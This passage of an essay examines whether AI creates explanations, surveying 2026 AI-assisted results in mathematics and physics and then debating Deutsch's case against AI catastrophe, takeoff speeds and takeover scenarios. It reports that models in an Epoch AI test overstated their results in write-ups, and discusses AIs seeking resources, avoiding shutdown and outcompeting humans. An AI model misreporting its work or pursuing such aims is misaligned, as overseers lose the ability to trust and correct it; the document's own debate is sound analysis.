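By late 2026, AI systems had helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. It is less clear whether they have created any explanations, because a program can find a correct answer without having an explanation of why it is correct. Deutsch doesn't think any test of behaviour can settle this. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". That story includes how they chose what to care about, which a list of solved problems doesn't show.

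### The quantum gravity test

According to Windows Central (2025), however, Deutsch has agreed that one hypothetical AI model would have general intelligence. In a conversation with him in September 2025, Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had found a theory of *quantum gravity*. Physicists have spent decades looking for such a theory, which would resolve the conflict between general relativity and quantum theory. GPT-8 could also explain how it had found the theory, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one.

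This is compatible with his view of tests. Nobody could use Altman's example as a routine exam, because nobody knows the answer. Physicists would have to read the theory, argue about it and look for experiments to test it, as they would if a person had proposed it. A model that failed might still have general intelligence, since every human physicist has failed so far.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. The objection applies to the usual meaning of AGI, but not to Deutsch's.

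If a language model produced a theory of quantum gravity, its account of why it chose that problem would be harder to judge than the theory. The model has been trained on writing about the lives of many scientists and could produce a convincing explanation of a decision it never made. People also invent reasons for their choices afterwards. Researchers could compare the model's account with records of what it did. The records might show that it came across the problem while working on something else, or that an employee told it to find such a theory, in which case it didn't choose the problem.

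### A candidate theory from November 2026

Fourteen months later, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposed a candidate quantum theory of gravity for spacetime without matter. Chandrasekaran developed several of the calculations and proofs with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, exchanging about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) over many months. He is a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

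Physicists often treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background. When they calculate how the ripples affect each other, they get infinities they can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts instead with the light rays that form the boundary of a finite region of spacetime. Gravity focuses these rays, and he argues that this keeps some quantities finite that would be infinite in the usual approach. He also argues that a region of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, and uses this to derive the known formula for black hole entropy.

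Within a week, *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026) identified gaps in the argument that the number of states is finite. Chandrasekaran measures the size of a region with a "clock", whose reading depends on how far light rays travel before they reach the region's edge. Gravitational waves delay the rays, so a limit on the reading limits both the area of the region and the waves inside it. He then has to show that the number of quantum states satisfying the limit is finite and not zero.

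Mogni tested the first claim in a simplified case, a perfectly round region. The uncertainty principle prevents the gravitational field from being completely still, and the remaining fluctuations raise the clock reading. Dividing a light ray into shorter stretches means counting more of these fluctuations, and Mogni's lower bound on their total effect grows with the square of the number of stretches. With enough stretches, even the lowest possible reading exceeds the limit, so no state satisfies it. Physicists often subtract such fluctuations, but Mogni proves that for one class of clocks, infinitely many states would then satisfy the limit. Nobody knows yet whether the full theory avoids these problems.

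The second claim has a different weakness. One part of the calculation gives a finite result only if the number of states is already finite, so Chandrasekaran needs an independent reason to think the number is finite.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim also noticed this circularity. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, suggests three checks for any theory of this kind, and doesn't think this one passes any of them:

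- It should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting the hole's possible states. Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect calculation.
- It should have the symmetry of general relativity, so that its predictions don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran assumes this symmetry without showing that any theory satisfies all his assumptions.
- It should turn into general relativity where quantum effects are small. Chandrasekaran's argument for this uses an operator that he never constructs.

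Oppenheim also had a group of AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude, list the known obstacles to this type of theory and check what the paper did about each. They listed 21 and found that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail of their work, but he knows the field well enough to be confident that Chandrasekaran hasn't established the theory.

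Chandrasekaran ends with open questions. He has not yet calculated how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other, which he calls an important test. He also asks whether two versions of the theory could agree about large-scale gravity but predict different probabilities for the same measurement. In Deutsch's terms, he is asking whether the theory is hard to vary. If physicists can reorder the operators and get a different theory that fits everything we know equally well, the original order explains very little.

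So this paper doesn't fulfil Altman's condition, and wouldn't have even if the theory had been right, because Chandrasekaran chose the problem. But it does suggest that AI can contribute to both halves of Popper's method, since GPT-6 Astra helped to develop a conjecture and Claude helped to criticise it.

### Solving a problem that someone else set

Mathematicians can check an AI's work much more reliably than physicists can. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like this.

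According to Fortune (2026), the recent run of results began in mid-2025, when AI models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its model had shown that a solution can break down after a finite time if an outside force stirs the fluid in a certain way.

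The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the *Riemann hypothesis* that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which seem to turn up irregularly but become fairly predictable in large groups. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, so the estimate is off by about 130. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a guarantee that, for any x above 2,657, the error is less than

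√x × ln x ÷ 8π

For x = 1,000,000, this is about 550. Computers had confirmed the guarantee for many values of x, but only a proof could cover all of them.

Alpöge published the proof as Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. He checked all the files by computer, then ran a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. Neither check found an error. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to VentureBeat, Luke Sernau and collaborators later produced a version more than 200 times shorter, at roughly 76,000 lines.

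Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but people also need to know that the formal statement it proves means what they think it means. Rubinstein explains why the theorems in Alpöge's code express the Riemann hypothesis. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Valiant made in 1979 about which algebraic calculations are too long to be practical. Anthropic left it to AI readers to compare the formal statements with the informal ones.

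These proofs avoid a common problem with testing other minds. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that we lack good ways to measure how machines think. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny movements people made when he reached the right answer. Claude could not have picked up a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its users in this way, because none of them knew one.

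A single success might be luck, so it helps to know how often a model fails. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean, reported that about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with code that a computer could check.

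A mathematician who made progress on one open problem in eleven, at the first attempt and in many different fields, would be extraordinary. But people gave the model both the problems and the history of earlier work on them, as the physicist Adam Frank points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). Frank compares mathematics to chess because both have formal rules that suit machines. He expects much less from AI in the other sciences, where researchers have to learn what exists before they can explain it and nobody can anticipate what a new experiment will show.

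Frank is right that a machine can't replace an experiment by thinking, but that limit applies to people too. The comparison with chess also leaves out how mathematicians find proofs. Lean's rules determine whether each step is valid, but not which of the countless valid steps will help complete a proof.

### Inventing a method

Solving a hard problem usually requires a new way of attacking it. The method Alpöge and Claude used to prove the Riemann hypothesis was new, but it grew out of an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. Stepanov's argument involves something like differentiation, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a promising idea in a much simpler setting and worked out where it might apply. He and Claude then replaced the differentiation step with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested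 how long the chain should be. By the end, Claude was working in an area of mathematics that Alpöge didn't know well.

People contributed similarly to a physics result that OpenAI published the same month. Physicists want to define the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, on a grid of separate points so that they can calculate with it more reliably. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied the strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

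It can be hard to tell where an idea came from. The day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a similar result that he and Alpöge had found for a simpler set of equations. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of misconduct. The mathematician András Juhász compares a model that has a conversation in its training data to a person who forgets a conversation and later "rediscovers" an idea from it. He does not claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has denied it, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026).

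Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by testing a model on a discovery it hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent an AI training method that worked as well as one people had recently developed. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

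Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. They still didn't fully solve the task, which suggests that part of the difficulty was getting the method to work rather than thinking of it. Epoch AI used only one discovery, so the test can't show how the models would do on others. Most human researchers would also fail to reinvent a particular colleague's best idea on demand.

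AI has done better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended tasks in AI research. It designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran them. They also recruited 24 human experts and compared Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt at each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so work that took the expert 230 hours of machine time would take it about 100 on the same machine. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

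In Popper's account, choosing an experiment means working out where competing guesses disagree, so this is good evidence that AI can do an important part of research. But people had decided what the research was for. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. This shows that agents could do a whole project badly in July 2026, but the study had only two questions, and newer models had overtaken the ones it used by the end of the year, so it doesn't show that agents can't do a project well.

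### Predicting without explaining

A system can also give correct answers without having the explanation that people would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict them very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to

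m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> ÷ r<sup>2</sup>

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. A planet at twice the distance feels a quarter of the force.

The researchers trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already been using the law. But the forces it predicted followed a complicated formula that made no physical sense, and the formula changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network could predict the planets' motion without using the law that explains it, much as someone who has watched many conjuring tricks can predict how each will end without knowing how it is done.

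In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the result depends on the network's training. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its training data, it learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done in the seventeenth century. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse and began to represent the forces instead, as Newton did.

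So the same type of network can learn either a pattern or something much closer to the law behind it. But Liu and colleagues already knew that a planet's next movement depends only on its present state, which Newton had to discover, and they built this into the training. The network's success shows that such systems can contain the right explanation, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would find it without help.

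Modern language models are trained on texts that explain Newton's law of gravity, so asking them for it can't show whether they could have discovered it. Hassabis has suggested training a model only on texts from before 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a good test of whether a model can produce an explanation that was not in its input. However, a model might fail because it had too little to learn from, since much less text survives from before 1911 than people have written since. If it succeeded, researchers would have to make sure that its training data contained no later footnotes or prefaces. They would also have to avoid giving it the main idea, for example by asking whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime, since thinking of that is the hardest part.

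### Posing a good question

In late November 2026, less than a week after Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of real creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question to match the hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He predicts that when AI is surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, the same colleague will dismiss it as simple engineering and say that real intelligence would mean colonising the whole galaxy.

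He also explains why the colleague's standard is unfair. A question becomes as famous as the Riemann hypothesis only after many mathematicians have tried and failed to answer it, which takes years. The best AI models had been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year, so none of their questions could have become that famous yet, however good they were.

AI can already pose more modest questions. By April 2026, some systems could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with very little human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). No single result by then was a major breakthrough, but some were as good as work that mathematicians publish in professional journals.

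A program can easily produce new conjectures by combining existing concepts in endless ways, but finding one worth the effort is much harder. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) gives an example from his own career as a mathematician. He considers one theorem in an unpublished paper to be his second-best result, although the exact statement was easy to write down and the proof takes only a few pages and was, as he knew from the start, straightforward. The hard part was sensing that there ought to be "something like" this theorem and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, and the same language appears in a 700-page book.

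No AI result from 2026 clearly shows this ability. In the best-known cases, people chose the problem and stated it using existing concepts. But an AI that had to invent useful concepts while solving the problem might have done some of what Bessis describes without anyone noticing, since most people look only at the final theorem.

Researchers could compare AI-generated questions with human ones without waiting for any to become famous. They could mix the two, remove the names and ask experts which questions they would most like to work on. A few years later, they could count how many of each kind had led to further work. Asking experts would take only a few weeks, but they would probably favour questions that resemble the ones they already study. The later count would give unfamiliar questions a better chance.

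### Whether theorems are the point of mathematics

Some mathematicians think AI could prove any number of theorems and still miss the purpose of their subject. Guillen argues that the value of mathematics lies in the understanding people gain while they settle whether something is true. He follows the mathematician Bill Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians also absorb proofs and find new uses for them, which makes the next discoveries possible. Frank quotes an open letter in which leading mathematicians call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

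Guillen thinks mathematicians should feel pride rather than dread if a model produces a beautiful new idea, because the model built it from their work. He adopts the view, from an article by the social scientist Henry Farrell and three colleagues, that large models are a cultural technology that gives people access to what others have worked out. But a model that builds on mathematicians' work may still contribute something itself, since human mathematicians also build on other people's work.

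All of this could be seen as another case of moving the goalposts. Juhász writes in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians used to value solving problems more highly than building theories, and that solving an older problem brought more prestige. Now that AI has overtaken people at solving problems in some areas, he says, some have begun to describe the problems as only stand-ins for the theories, which AI is not yet good at. He adds that AI might soon become good at theories too.

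This seems accurate as a description of the profession. Bessis agrees that mathematicians gave the best jobs to people who proved the hardest theorems and gave almost no credit for definitions or clear explanations. But it is unfair to Thurston, who held the same view more than thirty years before AI could prove anything important. Someone can also have a bad motive for a correct argument. If AI systems prove theorems without anyone learning why they are true, something is missing, even if mathematicians complained about it only once their jobs were at risk.

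Juhász objects more strongly to the idea of keeping certain problems for humans. He compares it to cancer researchers refusing to let AI find a cure within weeks because they cared more about the understanding they gained from years of experiments. He argues that if mathematical problems matter to the public, their answers do too, and that a readable proof gives people new techniques to study, whether a human or an AI found it.

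This last point depends on the proof being readable. On 22 November, two days after Alpöge's announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide derived the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduced that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, which it left unproved. For a time, people knew beyond reasonable doubt that the hypothesis was true but had no complete, readable explanation of why.

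Bhattacharya, writing in *The Spectator*, worries that such accounts may never come. Most of the prestige goes to whoever is first, so once a machine has proved something, a mathematician has little reason to look for a more illuminating proof. This hasn't happened with the Riemann hypothesis. Sernau and others shortened the proof within days, and on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Bhattacharya may still be right about less famous results, since most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release won't attract that much attention. In June 2026, sixteen researchers published the Leiden Declaration, which calls for rules on transparency, credit and peer review, but Fortune's description mentions nothing that would reward people for explaining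 a machine's proof.

A machine could also write the explanation itself. If it can't, it may never have had one, or it may have one that it can't put into terms people understand. At a time when AI had made no big discoveries in mathematics, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Nature that we don't know what makes human mathematicians good at their work. He thought it unclear whether people have any "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative.

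Deutsch's criteria give some reason to think that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains an explanation. It has reach, because the same method also proves a more general hypothesis, which covers, for example, how often primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 7, 11 and 19 do. A list of calculations about primes in general would not have extended to such cases. The proof also has a recognisable central idea, which is its replacement for Stepanov's use of differentiation.

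Mathematicians could test whether Claude understands that idea by changing one of the proof's assumptions and asking Claude which step would fail and whether another route would still work. They could use Lean to check any repaired proof.

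## Whether advanced AI would outcompete humans

An AI could take most of the world's money and power without understanding its own proofs, and an AI that understood them perfectly could still lose to people who controlled its electricity. Deutsch expects artificial people to be no more dangerous as rivals than human ones. His opponents expect machines to outcompete humans just by being faster, more numerous or more skilled at thinking.

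### Deutsch's case against AI catastrophe

Deutsch sets out most of his case in his 2019 essay. It has five premises:

1. A true AGI would be a person, with a culture and a morality that it first learned from humans.
2. Better hardware would speed up human thought as well as the AGI's.
3. An AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy, including the computers they run on.
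4. People who belong to an open society have no inherent tendency to violence.
5. A mind forced to serve a single goal is worse at solving problems that nobody foresaw.

The host of the podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* says Deutsch concludes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans do. Deutsch thinks people should therefore deal with AGIs as they deal with each other, through laws, rights and education.

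Deutsch doesn't conclude that AGIs would be safe. In the podcast interview *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) asked him whether anything in principle prevents people from building a *paperclip maximiser*, Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Deutsch said no. He hopes that society would stop anyone from trying, but admits that its ways of correcting mistakes are imperfect. He distinguishes this hope from his argument that humans can in principle think anything an AGI can, which he regards as necessarily true. Someone could therefore accept all his views on computation and still expect a catastrophe.

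Advanced AI could outcompete humans even if both were able to understand the same things. When Spanish soldiers conquered the Aztec empire, both sides were universal explainers, so either could have learned everything the other knew. The Aztecs still lost to an alliance that had steel, horses and thousands of local troops, and that was helped by the smallpox the Spanish had accidentally brought with them.

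### The hardware time lag

Harris asked what would happen if AGIs thought a million times as fast as people, and so did about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that they would first have to get one year ahead, then five, and that people could still absorb their ideas at that stage, or talk them out of bad ones. He added that machines that took years to pull ahead would come before machines that did it in minutes, and that the same technology would provide add-ons for human brains.

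Suppose AGIs start at human speed, and their speed doubles at the end of every six months. After one year, they have done a year and a half of thinking, so they are six months ahead. After two years they are five and a half years ahead, which is about as far as Deutsch thinks people could follow. After five years they are more than 500 years ahead. Deutsch is right that the gap would be small at first, but in this example people would have only about two years to get their add-ons.

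People might not get faster hardware for their brains in time, because a faster chip and a way to connect it to a brain are separate inventions. Harris suggested that building a superhuman AI might be easier than working out how the brain encodes its thoughts, and that people might need the AI's help to connect to it. Deutsch called this "a bit implausible", and said that people could share in the extra speed and memory "in the long run". But an AGI can move to a new computer as soon as the machine is plugged in, while a person would need an operation already tested on others. Some people would refuse it, and many couldn't afford it.

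Deutsch expects to have plenty of time before AGI arrives. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* reports that Deutsch said in a talk that AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is imminent. But Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict future discoveries. If he is right, he can't know whether the brain add-on or the AGI will come first.

People already speed up their thinking with ordinary computers, but their eyes and ears limit how much this helps. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words. If a thousand AIs each write 100,000 words a day, that person can read about one word in 800. The person could ask another AI for a summary, but would then have to trust that summary.

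### What copies would share

Deutsch disagrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that punishing a robot would be impossible because its software could survive as a backup. A running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copies itself has to give up part of what it owns. Courts could therefore fine an AGI, as they fine people. If it used copies to escape blame, courts could treat it like a gangster who sends underlings to commit his crimes.

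This would work on an AGI that the courts could reach. The cost of hardware is less likely to hold back copying. Suppose a copy needs $5 worth of hardware an hour and does work that earns $50. One hour's profit then pays for nine more copies to work for an hour. The original AGI gives up nothing by sharing, just as a firm gives up nothing by hiring someone who brings in more than their wages. Copying would stay profitable until competition among the copies pushed the price of their work down to about $5 an hour, which a human doing the same work in a rich country could not live on.

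Humans also share their possessions with their children, but they usually wait about two decades before the children can do skilled work. A copy of an AI can start at once, with all the original's skills.

Copies might cooperate unusually well because they begin with the same knowledge and habits. But identical minds can still want incompatible things. Two copies that both want a bridge to stay open can work together, but if each wants to own the same house, they are rivals, and being alike only helps each guess what the other will do. Copies also share their weaknesses, so an opponent who finds a trick that works on one can try it on the rest.

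### Whether artificial people would be peaceful

In Walker's podcast, Deutsch estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks the proportion could be even lower for AGIs if people take the problem seriously. By his estimate, a billion artificial people who all had different minds would include about ten dangerous ones, and the police could probably cope.

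If a billion AGIs were copies of one mind, there would be a one in 100 million chance that all of them were dangerous, and otherwise none would be. The average number of dangerous AGIs would still be ten, but no police force could cope with a billion.

The estimate is also based on children who have human brains and grow up in human families. Harris asked whether an AGI's makers might design it differently. Deutsch answered that they couldn't avoid giving it our culture, because they have no other. He said it would start with our morality and change it when it thought it had found an improvement. He compared this to how people revise their inborn desires. Some choose celibacy, and parachutists turn an inborn fear of heights into fun.

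These examples show that minds can change a great deal from how they started. But if parachutists can overcome an evolved fear, an AGI could overcome a respect for human life that its makers gave it. Deutsch thinks that moral ideas, much like scientific ones, improve as people criticise them. Even if they do improve on average over the centuries, people living through a moral mistake might not survive until it is corrected.

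AGIs could outcompete humans without violence. If law-abiding AGIs could pay ten times as much as humans for land and electricity, humans would soon have little of either.

### Fixed goals and creativity

Pinker also doubts that AI will exterminate humanity, but for a reason that Deutsch rejects. He told Walker that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, an idea he traces to the philosopher David Hume. On this view, a powerful computer would have no reason to resent being a slave unless someone gave it a desire for freedom, and people could keep using AIs as tools. Deutsch replied that if people want a machine to be creative, "then it can't be obedient".

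Bostrom draws a warning from the same idea that reassures Pinker. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, an AI could understand human morality perfectly and still care only about paperclips. It would also seek money, computers and safety from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

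Deutsch argues that this can't be true of a creative mind. He imagines a creative machine in 1900 looking for better ways to generate electricity. It would have to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. To do this, he says, it would need values it could change, or it would eventually run into a dead end.

But steam engines and solar energy are only means of getting electricity. A father whose daughter is ill might learn biochemistry, sue an insurance company and move to another country, dropping each plan when it fails, without reconsidering whether he wants her to live. His goal is fixed but rules out almost no ideas. Similarly, a machine that wanted electricity above all else could still come to think about uranium.

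Deutsch argues from prehistory that narrow minds are bad at solving problems. When creativity went wrong then, he points out, the result was stasis rather than a planet converted into paperclips. But on his account, prehistoric people were unable to consider most ideas, while an AI with a fixed goal could consider any idea and assess whether it would serve that goal.

His argument is stronger when a machine must apply its goal in circumstances nobody imagined. A machine that has to cure cancer may need to decide whether a harmless tumour counts, or what to do about a patient who refuses treatment. It would have to interpret its goal, and might change that interpretation as it learned more. This is a good reason to doubt that a creative machine would pursue one unchanging goal, but not a reason to expect its later goals to suit humans.

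Deutsch also told Harris that a superintelligence is very unlikely to be short of atoms, because the universe has enough of them. However, the atoms on Earth are the easiest to reach, and an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would never have enough atoms.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Developers train today's AI models largely on human writing, so someone could accept the thesis and still expect these models to have mostly human aims.

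### The case that quantitative superiority is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that being able to understand everything a machine understands would save humans. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's companion site, they write that their argument holds at any speed of progress, as long as AIs eventually predict and steer events more skilfully than people do.

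*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* explains what it would mean for AI to surpass humans. Magnus Carlsen could start a chess game without one of his rooks and still beat most people. The stronger the player, the more pieces he can give up, so the handicap that makes a game even measures one player's superiority over the other. The paper also defines Alice as *instrumentally efficient* relative to Bob, within some domain, if Bob can't predict any of the ways in which she fails to get what she wants. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, that player should assume there is a good reason for it.

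This definition is useful because it doesn't require Alice to be perfect. Carlsen is efficient relative to ordinary players but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program. The definition also suggests that people should be suspicious of their own plans for outwitting a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would probably have thought of any flaw they could see.

But the chess example doesn't show how big the handicap would be. With enough extra pieces, a beginner can beat Stockfish. An AI would start with a very large handicap, because people own the power stations, the chip factories and the buildings where it runs. How long that handicap lasted would depend mostly on how much of this people chose to hand over, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power.

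Yudkowsky and Soares also use the stock market as an example of something smarter than almost anyone in a fairly broad domain. An uncle might buy Nintendo shares because he likes *Super Mario Bros.*, but the sellers have heard of the game too, so the price already reflects its success. Very few people can predict tomorrow's prices better than the market does. Nobody fears that the market will exterminate them, because it has no aims of its own. Superior prediction makes a machine dangerous only if the machine, or someone who controls it, has aims that harm people.

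So besides steady improvement, their argument requires that the machines' aims conflict with ours and that people don't keep enough of their initial advantage to prevent the conflict or win it. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from better prediction and steering.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a similar approach in a report on AGI safety, which he discussed with Filan (2022) in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. He compares AGI to a second intelligent species. He argues that an AI only as capable as a person could become far more powerful by copying itself, learning from its copies and helping to design its successors, even if it had no new kind of thought.

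### How much speed and copying would achieve

Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of an AI that is as good as a human researcher, and each copy thinks 10 times as fast. Together they do at most 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. They will do less useful work than that if they duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for results.

Waiting limits the gain, as it did for Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers with faster brains. If a project spends a fraction w of its time waiting for physical experiments, and the thinking becomes s times as fast, then the whole project becomes

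1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. If 20% of the work is waiting, thinking 10 times as fast gives 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), which is about 3.6. Even unlimited speed gives only 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
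| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Harris's AGIs might therefore do 20,000 years of thinking in a week and still learn almost nothing about how a drug affects people who take it for a decade.

Extra copies can work on many experiments at once, though they can't make any single one finish sooner. If the company gave each of its 1,000 copies a separate project with 20% waiting, it would do as much work in a year as about 3,600 human researchers working alone. Someone would also have to build enough laboratories for 1,000 projects.

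The formula assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same. Faster thinkers could reduce it, for instance by replacing some experiments with simulations. They could also concentrate on work that involves little waiting, such as mathematics, programming, trading and writing persuasive messages, where their advantage would be greatest.

These limits make an all-powerful machine less likely, but they don't protect a slower rival. If two countries begin the same ten-year weapons programme and one works 3.6 times as fast, it will finish in less than three years, more than seven years before the other.

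### The universality threshold

The table assumes that the AI already works as well as a human researcher. If AI became that good overnight, people would have no time to react. One reason to expect a sudden change is that minds may have a *universality threshold*, above which a mind could keep learning on its own and, given enough time, reach any level of ability. Minds below the threshold would eventually get stuck. Deutsch also thinks that the capacity to explain is all or nothing, so it might seem that an AI would go from harmless to unstoppable in a day.

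The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this doesn't follow. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepts that there may be such a threshold but expects AI to cross it without a sudden jump in what it can do:

1. Developers try to make each AI system as useful as they can.
2. If universality is very useful, they will give up other things to get it early, such as speed or low cost.
3. The first universal systems will therefore be slow or expensive, and worse than other AI systems at many tasks.
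4. They will become powerful only as developers improve them.

He thought that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018, but that it would have been too slow to be worth building.

Suppose the first universal AI needs 1,000 years to do what a human team does in one. Nobody would have any use for it. If its speed doubled every six months, it would match the team after about five years. Five years after that, it would do the team's year of work in about eight and a half hours. Achieving universality would have no visible effect at first, but the later gains in speed would transform the world within a decade.

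Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, by which he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so this takeoff is slow only compared with an overnight one. He expects AI systems slightly worse than an AGI to have enormous economic and military effects first, which would give people some warning.

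The usual objection, as Ngo describes it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is that humans became much more capable only a few million years after their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which was very rapid compared with earlier progress. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. When it began to favour the abilities that technology requires, small changes to the brain brought large gains. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities all the time, so they are unlikely to overlook such large gains.

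This is a good reply as long as developers know which abilities to look for. They can only select for abilities they measure, and might overlook one that matters a lot. Ngo examined Christiano's reply critically, but described the arguments on this question as speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a smooth change in the inputs can cause an abrupt change in the result. If each neutron in a nuclear reaction releases an average of 0.99 new ones, a reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will almost certainly have died out after 1,000 generations. If the average is 1.01, there will be about 21 million neutrons by then. AI might behave like this if each improvement made by AI systems led to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

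They also note that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and otherwise very similar, so an AI might need only a similar increase in size to cross a threshold of its own. But their own figures show that this comparison is loose. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, a 1,200-fold increase in four years. GPT-4 was much more useful than GPT-2, but it didn't differ from GPT-2 in the way humans differ from chimpanzees.

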